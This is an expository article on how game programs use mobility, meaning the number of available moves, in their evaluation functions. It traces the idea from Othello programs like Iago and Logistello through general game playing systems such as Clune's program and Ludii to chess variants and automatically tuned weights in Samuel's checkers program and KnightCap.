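A move in Othello must trap enemy discs between the new disc and another of the mover's own. A player's discs therefore give the opponent places to play only when they are next to empty squares, as discs on the outside of the occupied area are.

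Suppose 16 discs fill the four-by-four block in the middle of the board, from c3 to f6. Black has the four in the centre and White has the twelve around them. White leads 12–4 but has no legal move, because no empty square touches a black disc. Black can play on any of the 20 squares around the block. If Black plays d2, the disc on d3 flips and White gets five moves, all of them next to the new disc. Moves usually create new options for the opponent, so good players look for moves that create few.

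Something close to this happened in January 1981 at the Santa Cruz Open, a tournament for Othello programs. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1982) describes a game in which Rosenbloom's program, Iago, had 2 discs against 32 after 30 moves, but its opponent, The Moor, had lost almost all its mobility. Iago kept limiting The Moor to a few moves, all of them bad where possible, and won 51–13.

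Having few moves is dangerous mainly because a player who runs out of safe moves has to play on an X-square, a square diagonally next to a corner, as the novice in Rose's example did. This almost always lets the opponent take the corner. In the worst case the player cannot move at all. In June 1980 the world champion, Hiroshi Inoue, beat an early version of Iago 43–21 by making six moves in a row, two of them in corners, while Iago had to pass. That version gave each square a fixed value, highest for the corners, and ignored mobility.

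Where a player's discs are matters more than how few there are. Rosenbloom shows a position in which Black has 7 discs to White's 39 but only two legal moves, and both give White a corner.

### Stable discs and the last move

An opponent can flip a disc only along a line with one of the opponent's own discs on one side and an empty square on the other. A corner disc has no line with squares on both sides, so it is always stable. A disc elsewhere on the edge has one such line, along the edge, and an interior disc has four. Interior discs therefore rarely become stable until late in the game, which is why an early lead in discs means little.

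Taking even a corner can do a player more harm than good. In the first game of the 1980 world championship match, Jonathan Cerf played on an X-square and Takuya Mimura later took the corner next to it. This made Mimura's discs along the right side stable but allowed Cerf to secure the top and left sides, and Cerf won 44–20. Iago played on three X-squares against The Moor and gave up a corner each time.

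The last move is also valuable, because nobody can flip its discs back. A full game has 60 moves and Black starts, so White moves last unless a pass changes the order. Players call this advantage parity, and they apply the same idea to each separate group of empty squares. Parity depends partly on mobility. If only one player can move in a region, that player can wait to play there until the opponent runs out of other moves and has to pass. In *Keyano Unplugged*, Brockington (1997) changed the program Keyano to penalize losing access to such regions. The new version beat the old one in a match, even though the old one was allowed to search more positions to make up for its simpler evaluation.

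### How Iago evaluated a position

From about move 46, Iago could search to the end of the game and count discs. Before that, it evaluated a position at move n as

V = (312 + 6.24n) × edge stability + 36 × internal stability + C(n) × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility,

where C(n) is 50 + 2n up to move 25 and 75 + n afterwards. Each of the four terms runs from −1000 to 1000. Rosenbloom chose the first weights by opinion, played a limited number of variations against each other, and kept the best. They change over the game as follows:

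| Term | Weight at move 10 | Weight at move 25 | Weight at move 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge stability | 374 | 468 | 593 |
| Internal stability | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Current mobility | 70 | 100 | 120 |
| Potential mobility | 99 | 99 | 99 |

For current mobility, Iago counted a square twice for a player who alone could move there, and once for each player if both could. With p for the player's total and o for the opponent's, the term is

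1000 × (p − o) / (p + o + 2),

without the fraction. A lead of 4 to 1 scores 428 and a lead of 15 to 11 only 142, although the second lead is larger by one. Rosenbloom wanted this because an extra move helps most when moves are scarce. Slater's measure for chess, if it was the difference divided by the sum, has nearly the same form.

Potential mobility estimates the moves a player is likely to have later. Iago made three counts for each player: the opponent's discs that touch an empty square, called frontier discs; the empty squares that touch an opposing disc; and those squares again, counted once for every opposing disc they touch. In the four-by-four block, Black's counts are 12, 20 and 44, and White's are all zero. A legal move also requires the player to have a disc at the other end of the line, which the counts don't take into account. In the second game of the 1980 match, every lead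 in legal moves came after a peak in potential mobility, so the estimate was a useful forecast there. Mimura led early in potential mobility but never turned that into a lead in legal moves, and lost 43–21.

Iago measured edge stability by looking up each side of the board in a table. An edge has eight squares, each empty, black or white, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible arrangements. Rosenbloom first gave each disc a value based on its square and its safety. For example, a disc next to a corner was worth 1200 if stable and −25 if the opponent could flip it immediately. A program then worked backwards from full edges to emptier ones, using the estimated probability that each player could move on each square.

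Iago corrected separately for X-squares. Unless the opponent could use the X-square at once, Iago put the chance of losing the corner at 1 − n/120 on move n, which is 75% at move 30. The remaining term, internal stability, counted interior discs that had a stable neighbour of the same colour, or the edge of the board, on each of their four lines. It helped little, because close games seldom had many such discs before Iago could search to the end of the game.

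Mobility matters more than the table of weights suggests, because the edge term is often close to zero for the first half of the game. In Iago's win over a program called Reversi Challenger, the edge term stayed small until about move 30, when every move available to Reversi Challenger gave up a corner, and then rose sharply. Until then, Iago's choice of moves depended heavily on mobility. The large edge weight made Iago give up mobility once it could get a secure gain in exchange.

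Iago won all eight of its games at Santa Cruz, in a field of twenty programs. The version without mobility had come fifth of eight seven months earlier, in the tournament where it lost to Inoue. Iago had also changed in other ways and ran on a different computer, so the improvement cannot be credited to mobility alone. But deeper search does not seem to have decided these tournaments. In the earlier one, the two worst programs searched seven or eight plies, and the better ones only four or five. Cerf, by then world champion, wrote that the best programs at Santa Cruz were at least equal to the best human players, but he declined to play Iago.

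### When eleven moves are really four

Iago's closest game at Santa Cruz was against the program Aldaron. At move 42, Iago had eleven legal moves, but seven of them gave up a corner immediately. Its evaluation had been positive up to move 40 because it counted all eleven moves and its search did not reach far enough ahead to include the loss of the corner. The evaluation fell sharply once the search reached the bad moves. Aldaron then had a guaranteed 34–30 win until it made a mistake on move 59, which let Iago win by the same score. Because this was Aldaron's only loss, Rosenbloom admits that Iago won the tournament partly by luck, though Iago also won an unofficial rematch 40–24.

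The error can change which player seems to be ahead. Suppose the opponent had six safe moves and, for simplicity, every move counts once. Iago's formula gives 263 in its favour with eleven moves, but −166 with only the four that keep the corners.

Rosenbloom distinguished acceptable moves from unacceptable ones, but searching below every move to tell them apart would have taken too long. Aldaron used a faster method, classifying squares as good or bad in advance. Rosenbloom planned to add a second count to Iago that left out moves giving up a corner at once. This count would still include moves that lead to disaster later, and it would exclude sacrifices like Cerf's. It would also undervalue bad moves that may become useful later, since an X-square is often safe once either player has taken the corner.

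Even the simple count of both players' moves took more than 90% of the evaluation time. Counting one player's moves took 3.4 milliseconds, while all the other terms together took half a millisecond. Rosenbloom cut the total evaluation time from 7.3 to just under 4 milliseconds by counting one player's moves a ply earlier and by skipping counts that could not affect the choice. A program with a faster measure of mobility can search more positions in the same time, so it may play better even if the measure is less exact.

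### Bill and Keyano: weights from played games

The next leading program, Bill, made this trade-off. It kept tables of how discs could flip along each row, column and diagonal, and added up the entries. The total counts a move once for each direction in which it flips discs, so it can be larger than the number of moves. Brockington found that this total correlated with the final disc difference almost as well as the exact number of moves did, and used it in Keyano because it was much faster to compute.

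Lee and Mahajan also stopped choosing Bill's weights by hand. In *A pattern classification approach to evaluation function learning* (1988), they used Bayesian learning to estimate the probability of winning directly. They sorted example positions into wins and losses and estimated how the features were distributed in each group. If the two groups are equally large, and a combination of mobility and edge values is three times as common among wins as among losses, a position with that combination gets a 75% chance of winning. The method accounts for correlations, so two features that largely measure the same thing do not count twice. Hartmann's chess statistics did not account for them, because they compared features one at a time.

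Keyano's weights came from a linear regression, and correlated features caused trouble because the regression can give the weaker one a negative weight even though it goes with winning. Brockington therefore merged the whole-board count, a count for each quarter of the board, and parity into a single mobility feature. The value of extra flipping directions rose steeply at first and then levelled off, roughly like a logarithm. This supported Rosenbloom's guess that moves matter most when they are scarce. The weight of the mobility feature also rose rapidly as the game went on, perhaps because a late lead in moves has less time to disappear before the discs are counted.

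The choice of games also affects the weights. Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, warns against learning only from games between strong players. These players all know which features matter and try to maximise them, so the features hardly vary and get too little weight. Buro used about 60,000 games between programs, mostly started from unbalanced positions, and found the occasional blunder that lost a corner useful. By the same reasoning, statistics from master games, such as Slater's, may make mobility look less important than it is.

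### Logistello: mobility without a mobility term

Buro wrote Logistello, the dominant Othello program of the 1990s. In 1995 it had 13 features, two of which measured mobility. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) describes a later version with no mobility feature. Its evaluation adds up entries from tables for 46 overlapping groups of squares, including rows, columns, diagonals, edges and corners. Each way of filling a group with black discs, white discs and empty squares (19,683 ways for a three-by-three corner) has a separate weight for each of 13 stages of the game. Buro fitted about 1.2 million weights together, using several million positions from games the program had played against itself.

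The new version was much stronger. In 140-game tournaments at equal search depths, the old one won 26% to 35% of the points, and it had to search about two plies deeper to match the new one. In August 1997 Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0.

Buro dropped the mobility features and changed how the weights were fitted at the same time, and attributes the improvement to the fitting, so the comparison does not show that mobility was worthless. The older method estimated each pattern separately and seems to have compensated by giving mobility a large weight. The patterns, which were the same in both versions, already held much the same information as the mobility features, because every line along which discs can flip lies inside one of them. Their weights could in principle reproduce Bill's count of flipping directions exactly. They can also value a direction differently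 depending on the discs around it, and so treat a move that opens a corner as worse than a safe one. Parity kept its own term because whether the number of empty squares is odd or even depends on the whole board, which no single pattern covers.

Some neural networks learned to play for mobility without a mobility feature. In *Discovering Complex Othello Strategies Through Evolutionary Neural Networks*, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks by playing them against a random player and then a search program. The networks first learned to value particular squares and only later to play for mobility. According to Buro, an earlier network by Moriarty and Miikkulainen that looked one ply ahead won 70% of its games against a program that looked three plies ahead but ignored mobility. *Observing the evolution of neural networks learning to play the game of Othello* also reports that positional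 play came first and mobility later. These results are weaker evidence than a controlled test because "mobility" is the researchers' description of how the networks played, but no programmer had rewarded the networks for having moves.

Edax, one of the strongest programs today, also evaluates positions by adding up weights for board patterns, with no separate mobility term. Programs now need an evaluation for less of the game than Iago did. *OLIVAW* (2021), a paper on a self-taught Othello program, explains that the best programs take their first 10 to 20 moves from a database and play the last 20 to 30 perfectly. In between, they search hundreds of millions of positions per move.

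Mobility remains useful even when a program can search to the end. Buro mentions that the program Zebra partly uses "fastest-first" search in the endgame, which means first trying moves that leave the opponent few replies. This saves time because fewer replies usually mean fewer positions to search, though the final disc count still decides which move is best.

### What the solution of Othello leaves open

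*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed by computer search that Othello is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The game is weakly solved, which means that the result from the starting position and a way for each side to secure it are known, but not the value of every possible position. Takizawa used Edax to estimate the values of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares, and picked 2,587 whose values, if correct, would prove the draw. Confirming them required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and the search visited about 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all. The result contradicts the belief, which Brockington reported as widespread in 1997, that parity gave White a decisive advantage.

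Some positions that Edax had rated as lopsided took unexpectedly long to solve. Takizawa suggests that Edax's evaluation may have large, systematic errors in positions that seldom occur in real games. Turing's objection to Slater also applies here, since weights fitted to one kind of position may be a poor guide to another.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of mobility with exact values from this solution. Brockington came fairly close by correlating mobility with final disc differences, after using search to correct mistakes late in the games. But earlier mistakes remained, so the results still depended partly on who was playing. Exact values don't depend on the players, so if mobile positions had better exact values, the players' skill could not be the reason, whereas it could be for Slater's masters.

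Takizawa's raw results are public but are an awkward sample. In much of the proof, one side plays a single chosen move while the other tries every reply, and many of the searches established only who wins, not by how many discs. Positions from ordinary games would be better. According to Buro, by 2000 the fastest programs could work out within minutes who would win from positions with about 26 moves left. Researchers could compare such positions that have the same edge discs but different numbers of safe moves, to find out whether mobility has any value beyond helping to win corners.

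## Mobility as an all-purpose rule across many games

Logistello's 1.2 million weights were useless for any game except Othello. A general game playing program cannot prepare for one game in this way. According to Walȩdzik and Mańdziuk's *An Automatically-Generated Evaluation Function in General Game Playing*, it receives the rules of an unknown game, studies them for a few seconds or minutes, and then has to play, usually with less than a minute per move. The programmer must decide what the program will value before knowing the game's goal. This makes general game playing the closest test in games of whether one proxy serves many goals.

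Researchers at Stanford University began an annual competition for game-playing programs in 2005. They write the rules of each game in a Game Description Language, which *Fluxplayer* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2007) describes. A position is a list of facts, such as which piece stands on which square. Logical rules define the legal moves, their effects, when the game ends and how many points each player gets, from 0 to 100. The language has no built-in concept of a board, a piece or a capture, and the organisers scramble all the words except a few keywords, so a program cannot look up "queen". Researchers now also use games in this language to test language models, as in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026).

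### Piece values from an empty board

An earlier program, Metagamer, played a narrower class of chess-like games that includes chess, checkers, Chinese chess and shogi. *Strategy generation and evaluation for meta-game playing* (Pell, 1993) also describes a generator that invents new games of this class. Metagamer worked out what the pieces in each game were worth by analysing the rules before playing. It appears to have been the first program to derive useful piece values in this way.

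Pell printed some of these values, calculated with everything except mobility switched off, in a newsgroup thread, *deriving piece values from mobility* (Pell, 1993). Metagamer counts the squares each piece can reach in one move on an otherwise empty board, both from the piece's best square and on average. It then calculates "eventual mobility", which includes squares further away, in the same two ways. The piece's own square counts 1, a square one move away counts 1/2, a square two moves away 1/4, and so on. A bishop near the centre reaches 13 squares in one move and the other 18 squares of its colour in two, so its eventual mobility is 1 + 13/2 + 18/4 = 12. Adding the four numbers gives 95.7 for a queen, 68.5 for a rook, 44.7 for a bishop, 39.9 for a knight and 5.6 for a pawn.

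Eventual mobility matters most for the bishop. The mathematician Noam Elkies pointed out in the thread that a bishop is worth less than its raw mobility suggests, because it can never leave squares of one colour. A bishop reaches 8.75 squares on average and a knight 5.25, so raw mobility alone would make the bishop worth two-thirds more. Including eventual mobility reduces the difference to 12%.

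Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, estimated piece values from the results of about three million online games, adjusting for the players' ratings. Pav found that a bishop was worth 10% more than a knight, very close to Metagamer's figure. But Metagamer valued a queen at 17 pawns, while Pav's estimate was 9.6. Metagamer's main error is undervaluing the pawn, which has hardly any moves but can become a queen. Pav found that a pawn one step from promotion, with no enemy pawn able to stop it, was worth almost as much as a knight. Its value comes from moves it does not have yet, which Metagamer's mobility terms leave out.

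Counting squares can also rank two pieces in the wrong order. The Chess Variant Pages' *Getting More Data* describes an invented piece that moves one square horizontally or vertically, or jumps two squares diagonally. It can reach 5.75 squares on average, half a square more than a knight, but seemed weaker than a knight in 5,256 computer games.

### Clune's simplified game

Metagamer's programmer at least knew that there would be a board with pieces on it. Clune (2007), in *Heuristic Evaluation Functions for General Game Playing*, had to do without that assumption. Clune's program, which won the first Stanford competition, replaces the unknown game with a much simpler one whose value it can calculate exactly, and uses that value as its evaluation. The simple game has three main parts:

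- **Payoff (P)** estimates the points the player would get, from 0 to 100.
- **Control (C)** is relative mobility, from −1 to 1. It is the player's number of moves minus the opponent's, divided by the largest total for both players in any sampled position.
- **Termination (T)** estimates the probability that the game is over.

The program first needs features from which to estimate these quantities. It takes expressions from the rules and turns them into numbers, for example by counting how many black kings are on the board or how far a piece is from the last row. It then plays random moves to collect sample positions and calculates each feature's stability:

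stability = variance over all sample positions / average squared change from one position to the next

Suppose a feature has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 in eight successive positions. Its variance is 1.25 and its average squared change is 3/7, so its stability is about 2.9. A feature that alternates between 0 and 3 has a stability of only 2.25/9 = 0.25. The program keeps the stable features, on the theory that a quantity that changes sharply from one position to the next is a poor guide to who is winning.

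The program tests whether a feature helps or hurts the payoff by constructing two finished positions that differ only in that feature and comparing their points. For control, it fits a linear regression that predicts relative mobility from the stable features. The evaluation therefore estimates how many more moves a player with these pieces usually has than the opponent, rather than counting the legal moves in the current position. A check that limits the opponent to three replies for one ply would hardly affect this estimate, which is close to what Shannon wanted when he asked for mobility to count only if it lasts.

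The program combines the parts as a lottery. With probability T the game ends and the player gets P. Otherwise a second draw gives either a payoff based on control or P again, with probabilities SC and SP. These are the stabilities of control and payoff, scaled to add up to 1. The expected value is

v = T × P + (1 − T) × ((50 + 50C) × SC + P × SP).

Clune gives the control payoff as 100C in the paper's text but as 50 + 50C in the formula. The formula makes more sense because it gives 50 points when both sides have the same mobility.

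### One piece ahead in cylinder checkers

Clune's main example is cylinder checkers, in which the left and right edges of the board join up. In ordinary checkers the aim is to leave the opponent unable to move. Here it is to have more pieces than the opponent when one player cannot move or fifty moves have passed. After ten minutes of analysis, the program produced these functions for Red:

- P = 50 + 10 × (lead in total pieces)
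- C = 0.087 × (lead in kings) + 0.042 × (lead in ordinary pieces)
- T = 0.083 − 0.002 × (steps left before step 50)
- SP = 0.341 and SC = 0.659

Suppose Red is one ordinary piece ahead at the start. Then P is 60 and C is 0.042. The formula for T gives −0.017, which is not a possible probability, so we can take it as 0. The value is

v = (50 + 50 × 0.042) × 0.659 + 60 × 0.341 = 34.3 + 20.5 = 54.8.

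Control has almost twice the weight of payoff, but it contributes only 1.4 of the 4.8 points above an even score, because one extra piece barely changes the expected number of moves. Control matters more when Red turns an ordinary piece into a king. The king's greater mobility raises C by 0.045 and v by about 1.5 points. This is all of the king's extra value in this evaluation, because it still counts as one piece at the end and so leaves the payoff unchanged.

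Clune included termination so that a program would favor control early in the game and points late. The shift is small in this example, since T reaches only 0.083 at step 50, which raises the total weight on payoff from 34% to 40%. The program relies on its search to find the actual results of games that are about to end.

### What the program valued in other games

Clune tested the evaluations against a copy of the program that scored each position by the points the players would get if the game stopped there. The average scores were:

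| Game | Clune's evaluation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 0 |
| Racetrack corridor | 100 | 10 |
| Othello | 75 | 25 |
| Cylinder checkers | 59 | 41 |
| Chinese checkers (six players) | 42 | 30 |

Clune does not say how many games were played, and the baseline was weak. In chess it had almost no information for judging positions, since an unfinished game has no result, and in Othello it collected discs, which is a bad strategy for most of the game. The cylinder checkers match is the most informative about mobility. The baseline there already counted pieces, so Clune's evaluation mainly added control, and it beat the baseline 59 to 41.

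In chess, the program found no stable feature that affected the payoff, so its evaluation consisted entirely of control. The regression gave positive weights to queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, in that order. The table compares three sets of values, with a knight as 1 in each:

| Piece | Metagamer, mobility only | Clune's control term | Pav, from game results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
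| Knight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bishop | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Rook | 1.72 | 2.36 | 1.59 |
| Queen | 2.40 | 2.49 | 3.33 |

Neither program was given chess players' ranking of the pieces, but both arrived at the usual order. Material in chess therefore seems to be partly a measure of future mobility. A queen is valuable even when other pieces block it, because it will probably have many moves later. A program that counts only current moves leaves this out. Wilson's *Exploring an unusual evaluation function* (2020) describes a chess program that compared only the two sides' numbers of legal moves. One problem raised in the discussion was that rooks tend to stay inactive for longer than the program could look ahead.

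Mobility may not fully explain the match, though. Every chess piece except the pawn captures the same way it moves, so a piece that reaches more squares also threatens more. An article on The Chess Variant Pages argues that the power to capture matters more than mobility. The question cannot be settled with ordinary chess pieces, but it could be with a piece that moves like a knight and captures like a queen.

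In Othello, no stable feature predicted control, so the evaluation left out mobility and counted only discs in the corners and along the edges. Yet having moves matters more in Othello than having discs. A player's moves depend on how the discs are arranged, which Clune's simple counts did not capture. The analysis was also rough, giving one corner a weight of 3.4 and the opposite corner 0.8, although all four corners are equivalent.

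Control was misleading in Racetrack corridor, a game in which each player races a piece down a lane and can place a few walls in the opponent's way. The control function gave White credit for walls in White's own lane, which Clune calls unintuitive. The likely reason for this credit is that Black uses up a possible move by placing a wall, so White gains relative mobility by being blocked. The harm was small because control was unstable in this game and got a weight of only 0.27, while the distance to the goal got the rest.

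### Why simulation took over

Schiffel and Thielscher's Fluxplayer, which won the 2006 competition, estimated how nearly a position satisfied the conditions for winning instead of using mobility as a general aim. If a player needs three things to be true, a position scores higher when two are true than when only one is. The program also tried to prolong the game until it had met its goal. Scoring positions this way ties the evaluation to the goal from the beginning, but it helps less when the winning condition, like checkmate, gives little sign of partial progress.

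The next winner, CadiaPlayer, won in 2007 and 2008 without an evaluation function. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by playing games out to the end. In the second half of the 2007 preliminaries it took over 85% of the available points, while its closest rivals took less than 70%. Björnsson and Finnsson (2009) explain in *CADIAPLAYER* that an evaluation derived automatically from the rules may miss something essential and, in the worst case, make the program pursue the wrong objective. A simulated game ends with the real payoff, so having more moves available raises a position's score only if it leads to better results in that game. By 2008, Clune's program could also switch to simulation.

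Simulation produces errors of its own. In Breakthrough, players race to get a piece to the far side of the board. Björnsson and Finnsson show a position where Black can advance a piece and win against every reply except one, which captures the piece. Most random simulations don't include the capture, so the advance looks excellent at first. Chess-like games are also difficult because random play can go on for a very long time without progress.

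Piece values helped with this second problem. In *Learning Simulation Control in General Game-Playing Agents*, Finnsson and Björnsson (2010) had CadiaPlayer learn the value of each type of piece from its simulations and use these values to choose captures. In Skirmish, a chess-like game about capturing pieces, the new version won 97% of its games against the method that had won the 2008 competition. In Breakthrough, where it learned the value of squares instead, it won only 40%. Walȩdzik and Mańdziuk later combined simulation with a full evaluation function, which worked better than simulation alone. They borrowed Clune's idea of stability but not his model of payoff, control and termination, so their program had no built-in preference for mobility.

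### Mobility in 695 games

The largest comparison of mobility with other simple rules uses Ludii, a system with a large collection of mostly traditional board games. In *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*, Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021) tested the rules on the 695 games in which two or more players take turns and nothing is hidden. For each game, they played programs with different evaluation rules against one another, all searching two plies ahead. They also tested each rule in reverse. For mobility, one program tried to have as many moves as possible and another as few as possible.

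| What the program counted | Win rate when seeking more | Games where this was the single best rule | Win rate when seeking less | Games where this was the single best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own pieces | 62.1% | 181 | 39.9% | 12 |
| Legal moves | 57.8% | 65 | 43.6% | 13 |
| Moves to different squares | 57.6% | 53 | 44.7% | 6 |
| Progress towards a line of pieces | 54.9% | 73 | 44.3% | 3 |

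A program that scored every position as zero won 48.5% of its games. Seeking more moves is therefore better than having no preference, and clearly better than seeking fewer. The mobility rule works across games with very different rules, which supports using it as a default. But counting pieces did better on average and was the best single rule in almost three times as many games. Stephenson and colleagues note that the two often work well together, though they did not test combinations in this study.

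In 13 games, about 2% of the collection, a program did best by minimising its moves. Some of these results may be due to chance, since the researchers guaranteed only ten matches against each set of opponents. Counting all the rules in the study, a reversed rule did best in 91 games, or 13%.

Choosing a rule to suit each game works better than using the same one everywhere. The researchers trained a model to predict the best rule from the elements in a game's description, such as dice, tracks and captures. Its choices would win 71% of games on average, compared with 62% for always counting pieces and about 79% for perfect choices. *Automatic Generation of Board Game Manuals* (2021) reports that Ludii stores separate weights for many of its games, including weights for mobility, which a designer can set by hand or a program can tune.

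These averages also depend on which games people have invented and preserved. Traditional games probably favour mobility more than a random sample of possible goals would, because a game in which having choices was usually bad might not be much fun.

### The same pieces with another goal

A stricter test of mobility keeps the board and the pieces but changes how to win. In atomic chess, the pieces move as usual, but each capture sets off an explosion that removes the capturing piece and any neighbouring pieces other than pawns. Pav found that pieces are worth less in atomic chess than in ordinary chess. Metagamer's mobility terms would give them the same values in both games, because their moves on an empty board are the same.

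In antichess, where players try to get rid of their pieces, Pav found that pieces have negative value. A player wins by having no legal move on their turn, so Slater's argument from checkmate would favour having few moves. Grandmasters nonetheless try to keep many moves available, which helps them avoid forced captures, so mobility can be useful during the game even though the winner must end with no moves.

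Mobility is a poor guide to who is winning. In antichess, a computer search has proved that White wins by starting with 1.e3, while starting with 1.d3 gives Black an easy win. If White could move again immediately, White would have 30 legal moves after 1.e3 and 27 after 1.d3. A difference of three moves gives little hint that one opening wins and the other loses.

Programmers of variant engines have changed the piece values a great deal. Sjeng plays both suicide chess, which has the same basic aim as antichess, and losers chess, in which the king can still be checkmated. A copy of its code published by Apple lists these values:

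| Piece | Ordinary chess | Losers chess | Suicide chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 100 | 80 | 15 |
| Knight | 310 | 320 | 150 |
| Bishop | 325 | 270 | 0 |
| Rook | 500 | 350 | 150 |
| Queen | 900 | 400 | 50 |
| King | 4000 | 1000 | 500 |

In suicide chess, Sjeng values the queen, the most mobile piece, at a third of a knight and the bishop at nothing, probably because the opponent can easily force long-range pieces into unwanted captures. Material value therefore no longer reflects stored mobility. If Sjeng adds these values up as it does in ordinary chess, its evaluation also favors keeping most of its pieces, which conflicts with Pav's negative values. Pav's estimates come from games between people, many of them weak players, which could explain some of the difference.

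There is less evidence on how engines weight mobility itself. Pell's *METAGAME Game-Playing Workbench 2.0.0* came with losing versions of chess and checkers and let users set the weight of mobility separately for each game. Sjeng's code for losers chess, in Debian's *leval.c*, has a separate function for bishop mobility, so its programmer thought mobility was worth measuring even when the aim was to lose pieces. Multi Variant Stockfish, a version of Stockfish for chess variants, has separate weights in each variant for attacks on the king. Self-taught programs don't need such settings because they can learn each variant from scratch, as AlphaZero did for Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020).

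## What automatic tuning did with mobility in chess and checkers

A programmer can let a procedure adjust the weight for mobility until the program plays better, instead of choosing the weight by hand. The programmer still decides what to count. The tuned weights are hard to interpret, although they seem to offer an impartial estimate of how much mobility is worth.

### Samuel's checkers program

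Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote the first well-known program of this kind. A checkers player who cannot move loses, so mobility is close to the aim of the game. Even so, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) treated the number of pieces as the main guide until the end.

An early version of Samuel's checkers program had four terms with fixed weights. Samuel chose the weights by comparing the program's preferences with moves that checkers masters recommended. If the program rated L of the other legal moves below the master's move and H above it, the score was (L − H)/(L + H), so seven moves below and one above gave 0.75. The worst set of weights scored 0.2 and the set he adopted scored about 0.6. In the adopted set, pieces mattered most, followed by "denial of occupancy", mobility, and a mixture of centre control and advancement.

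Samuel measured mobility in two ways. Total mobility was the number of squares to which a player could move at least one piece, ignoring captures. Denial of occupancy was the number of those squares where the opponent could then capture the piece without losing one in return. Subtracting denial of occupancy from total mobility gives "undenied mobility", the number of safe squares.

A later version of Samuel's checkers program chose its own weights and used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38. After each move, it compared its earlier score with a new one that looked further ahead. If the score had risen, the program gave more weight to terms that had been favourable and less to those that had been unfavourable. Terms that repeatedly had the weakest correlation with changes in the score went back to the reserve list. Samuel kept the term for pieces fixed, because the program would have learned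 to lose its pieces if that term's sign had been reversed. The procedure could therefore compare mobility with other positional features, but could not show whether mobility mattered more than material.

After 42 games the program had discarded total mobility, which it had adjusted 608 times, and undenied mobility, which it had adjusted 707 times. That looks like strong evidence against mobility until one sees which terms had the largest weights:

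| Term | Correlation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Undenied mobility combined with centre control | 0.45 | −2¹⁸ |
| Kings in the centre | 0.40 | +2¹⁶ |
| Undenied mobility combined with centre control, in another way | 0.35 | −2¹⁴ |
| Undenied mobility combined with denial of occupancy | 0.33 | −2¹³ |
| Denial of occupancy combined with total mobility | 0.27 | −2¹¹ |

The combined terms are yes-or-no conditions, such as being ahead in one feature but not the other. Four of the top five include mobility, so the program kept much of the information from the plain counts it had dropped.

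Samuel counted mobility for the player about to move but credited the result to the other player, so even a plain mobility term would have needed a negative weight to reward having more moves. The minus signs therefore do not mean that mobility was bad. The sizes of the weights are also misleading, because each weight is a power of two whose exponent is about 40 times the term's correlation. This gives the first term 128 times the weight of the fifth, although its correlation is only 1.7 times as high. The weights had not settled either. The program had adjusted the top term only 84 times, and it discarded twelve more terms over the next 20 games.

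In 2001, Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila applied automatic tuning to Chinook, a checkers program that had won the man-machine world championship. According to Gomboc's 2004 master's thesis, the tuning found weights that worked as well as Chinook's hand-tuned ones, and the tuning worked best when the program searched as deeply in training as it would in play. So the best weight for a feature depends partly on how far the program looks ahead.

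### KnightCap

The chess program KnightCap learned by playing people and other programs on the internet. In *KnightCap*, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver started it with values of 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen, and set every other weight to zero. Its rating rose from about 1650, typical of a reasonable club player, to 2150, the level of a human master, after 308 games in three days. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95%.

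The method, temporal-difference learning, develops Samuel's idea of making earlier scores agree with later ones. Let Jₜ be the score at the end of the best line KnightCap finds at its move t, and let dₜ = Jₜ₊₁ − Jₜ be the change by its next move. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight of a feature with value fₜ changes by

Δw = α × Σₜ fₜ × (dₜ + λdₜ₊₁ + λ²dₜ₊₂ + …),

where α sets the speed of learning and λ was 0.7. A change in the score three moves later therefore counts for 0.7³, or 34%, as much as an immediate one. If KnightCap's score tends to rise after positions in which it has a mobile bishop, the weight for such bishops rises too. To avoid learning to expect blunders, KnightCap ignored an increase in its score unless it had predicted the opponent's move.

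More than half of KnightCap's weights were for mobility. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver explain in *Learning to Play Chess* that the program had a separate weight for each combination of piece type (except pawns), rank, and number of available moves up to ten. It had a second set for moves to squares that KnightCap controlled. Each of the four stages of the game therefore had 800 mobility weights out of about 1,470. In the final stage, when it was trying to force mate, KnightCap used little besides the mobility of the enemy king and the distance between the kings.

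KnightCap could thus have learned that mobility matters more in the endgame than in the middlegame, or matters only up to a point. But Baxter and colleagues plotted only the weights for castling and doubled pawns over time, and the rise in rating came from all the features together, not from mobility alone. They also reported that when they let the value of a pawn change, it fell by less than 7% over 1,764 games.

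The results also depended on where the learning started and whom the program played. When every weight started at the value of a pawn, KnightCap's rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games. A version that learned from 600 games against itself scored 11% against the version trained online. KnightCap was slow to learn some weights that had been set by hand, such as the large bonus for an unstoppable pawn, because the situation was rare. Many of the 800 mobility weights must have had the same problem, since a position with a queen on the seventh rank and exactly two moves for it is also rare.

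### Evolving the weights

A genetic algorithm starts with many random sets of weights, keeps those that do best, and mixes and randomly changes them to produce the next generation. One way to find the best sets is to have them play each other. According to *Genetic Algorithms for Mentor-Assisted Evaluation Function Optimization* (2017), this had limited success in chess because it took so many games that researchers could tune only a few weights.

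In *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs*, David, van den Herik and colleagues (2017) started with random weights and selected them by how well they reproduced the moves in a database of grandmaster games. They then improved the best sets by evolving them against one another. The resulting program outperformed a two-time computer world champion.

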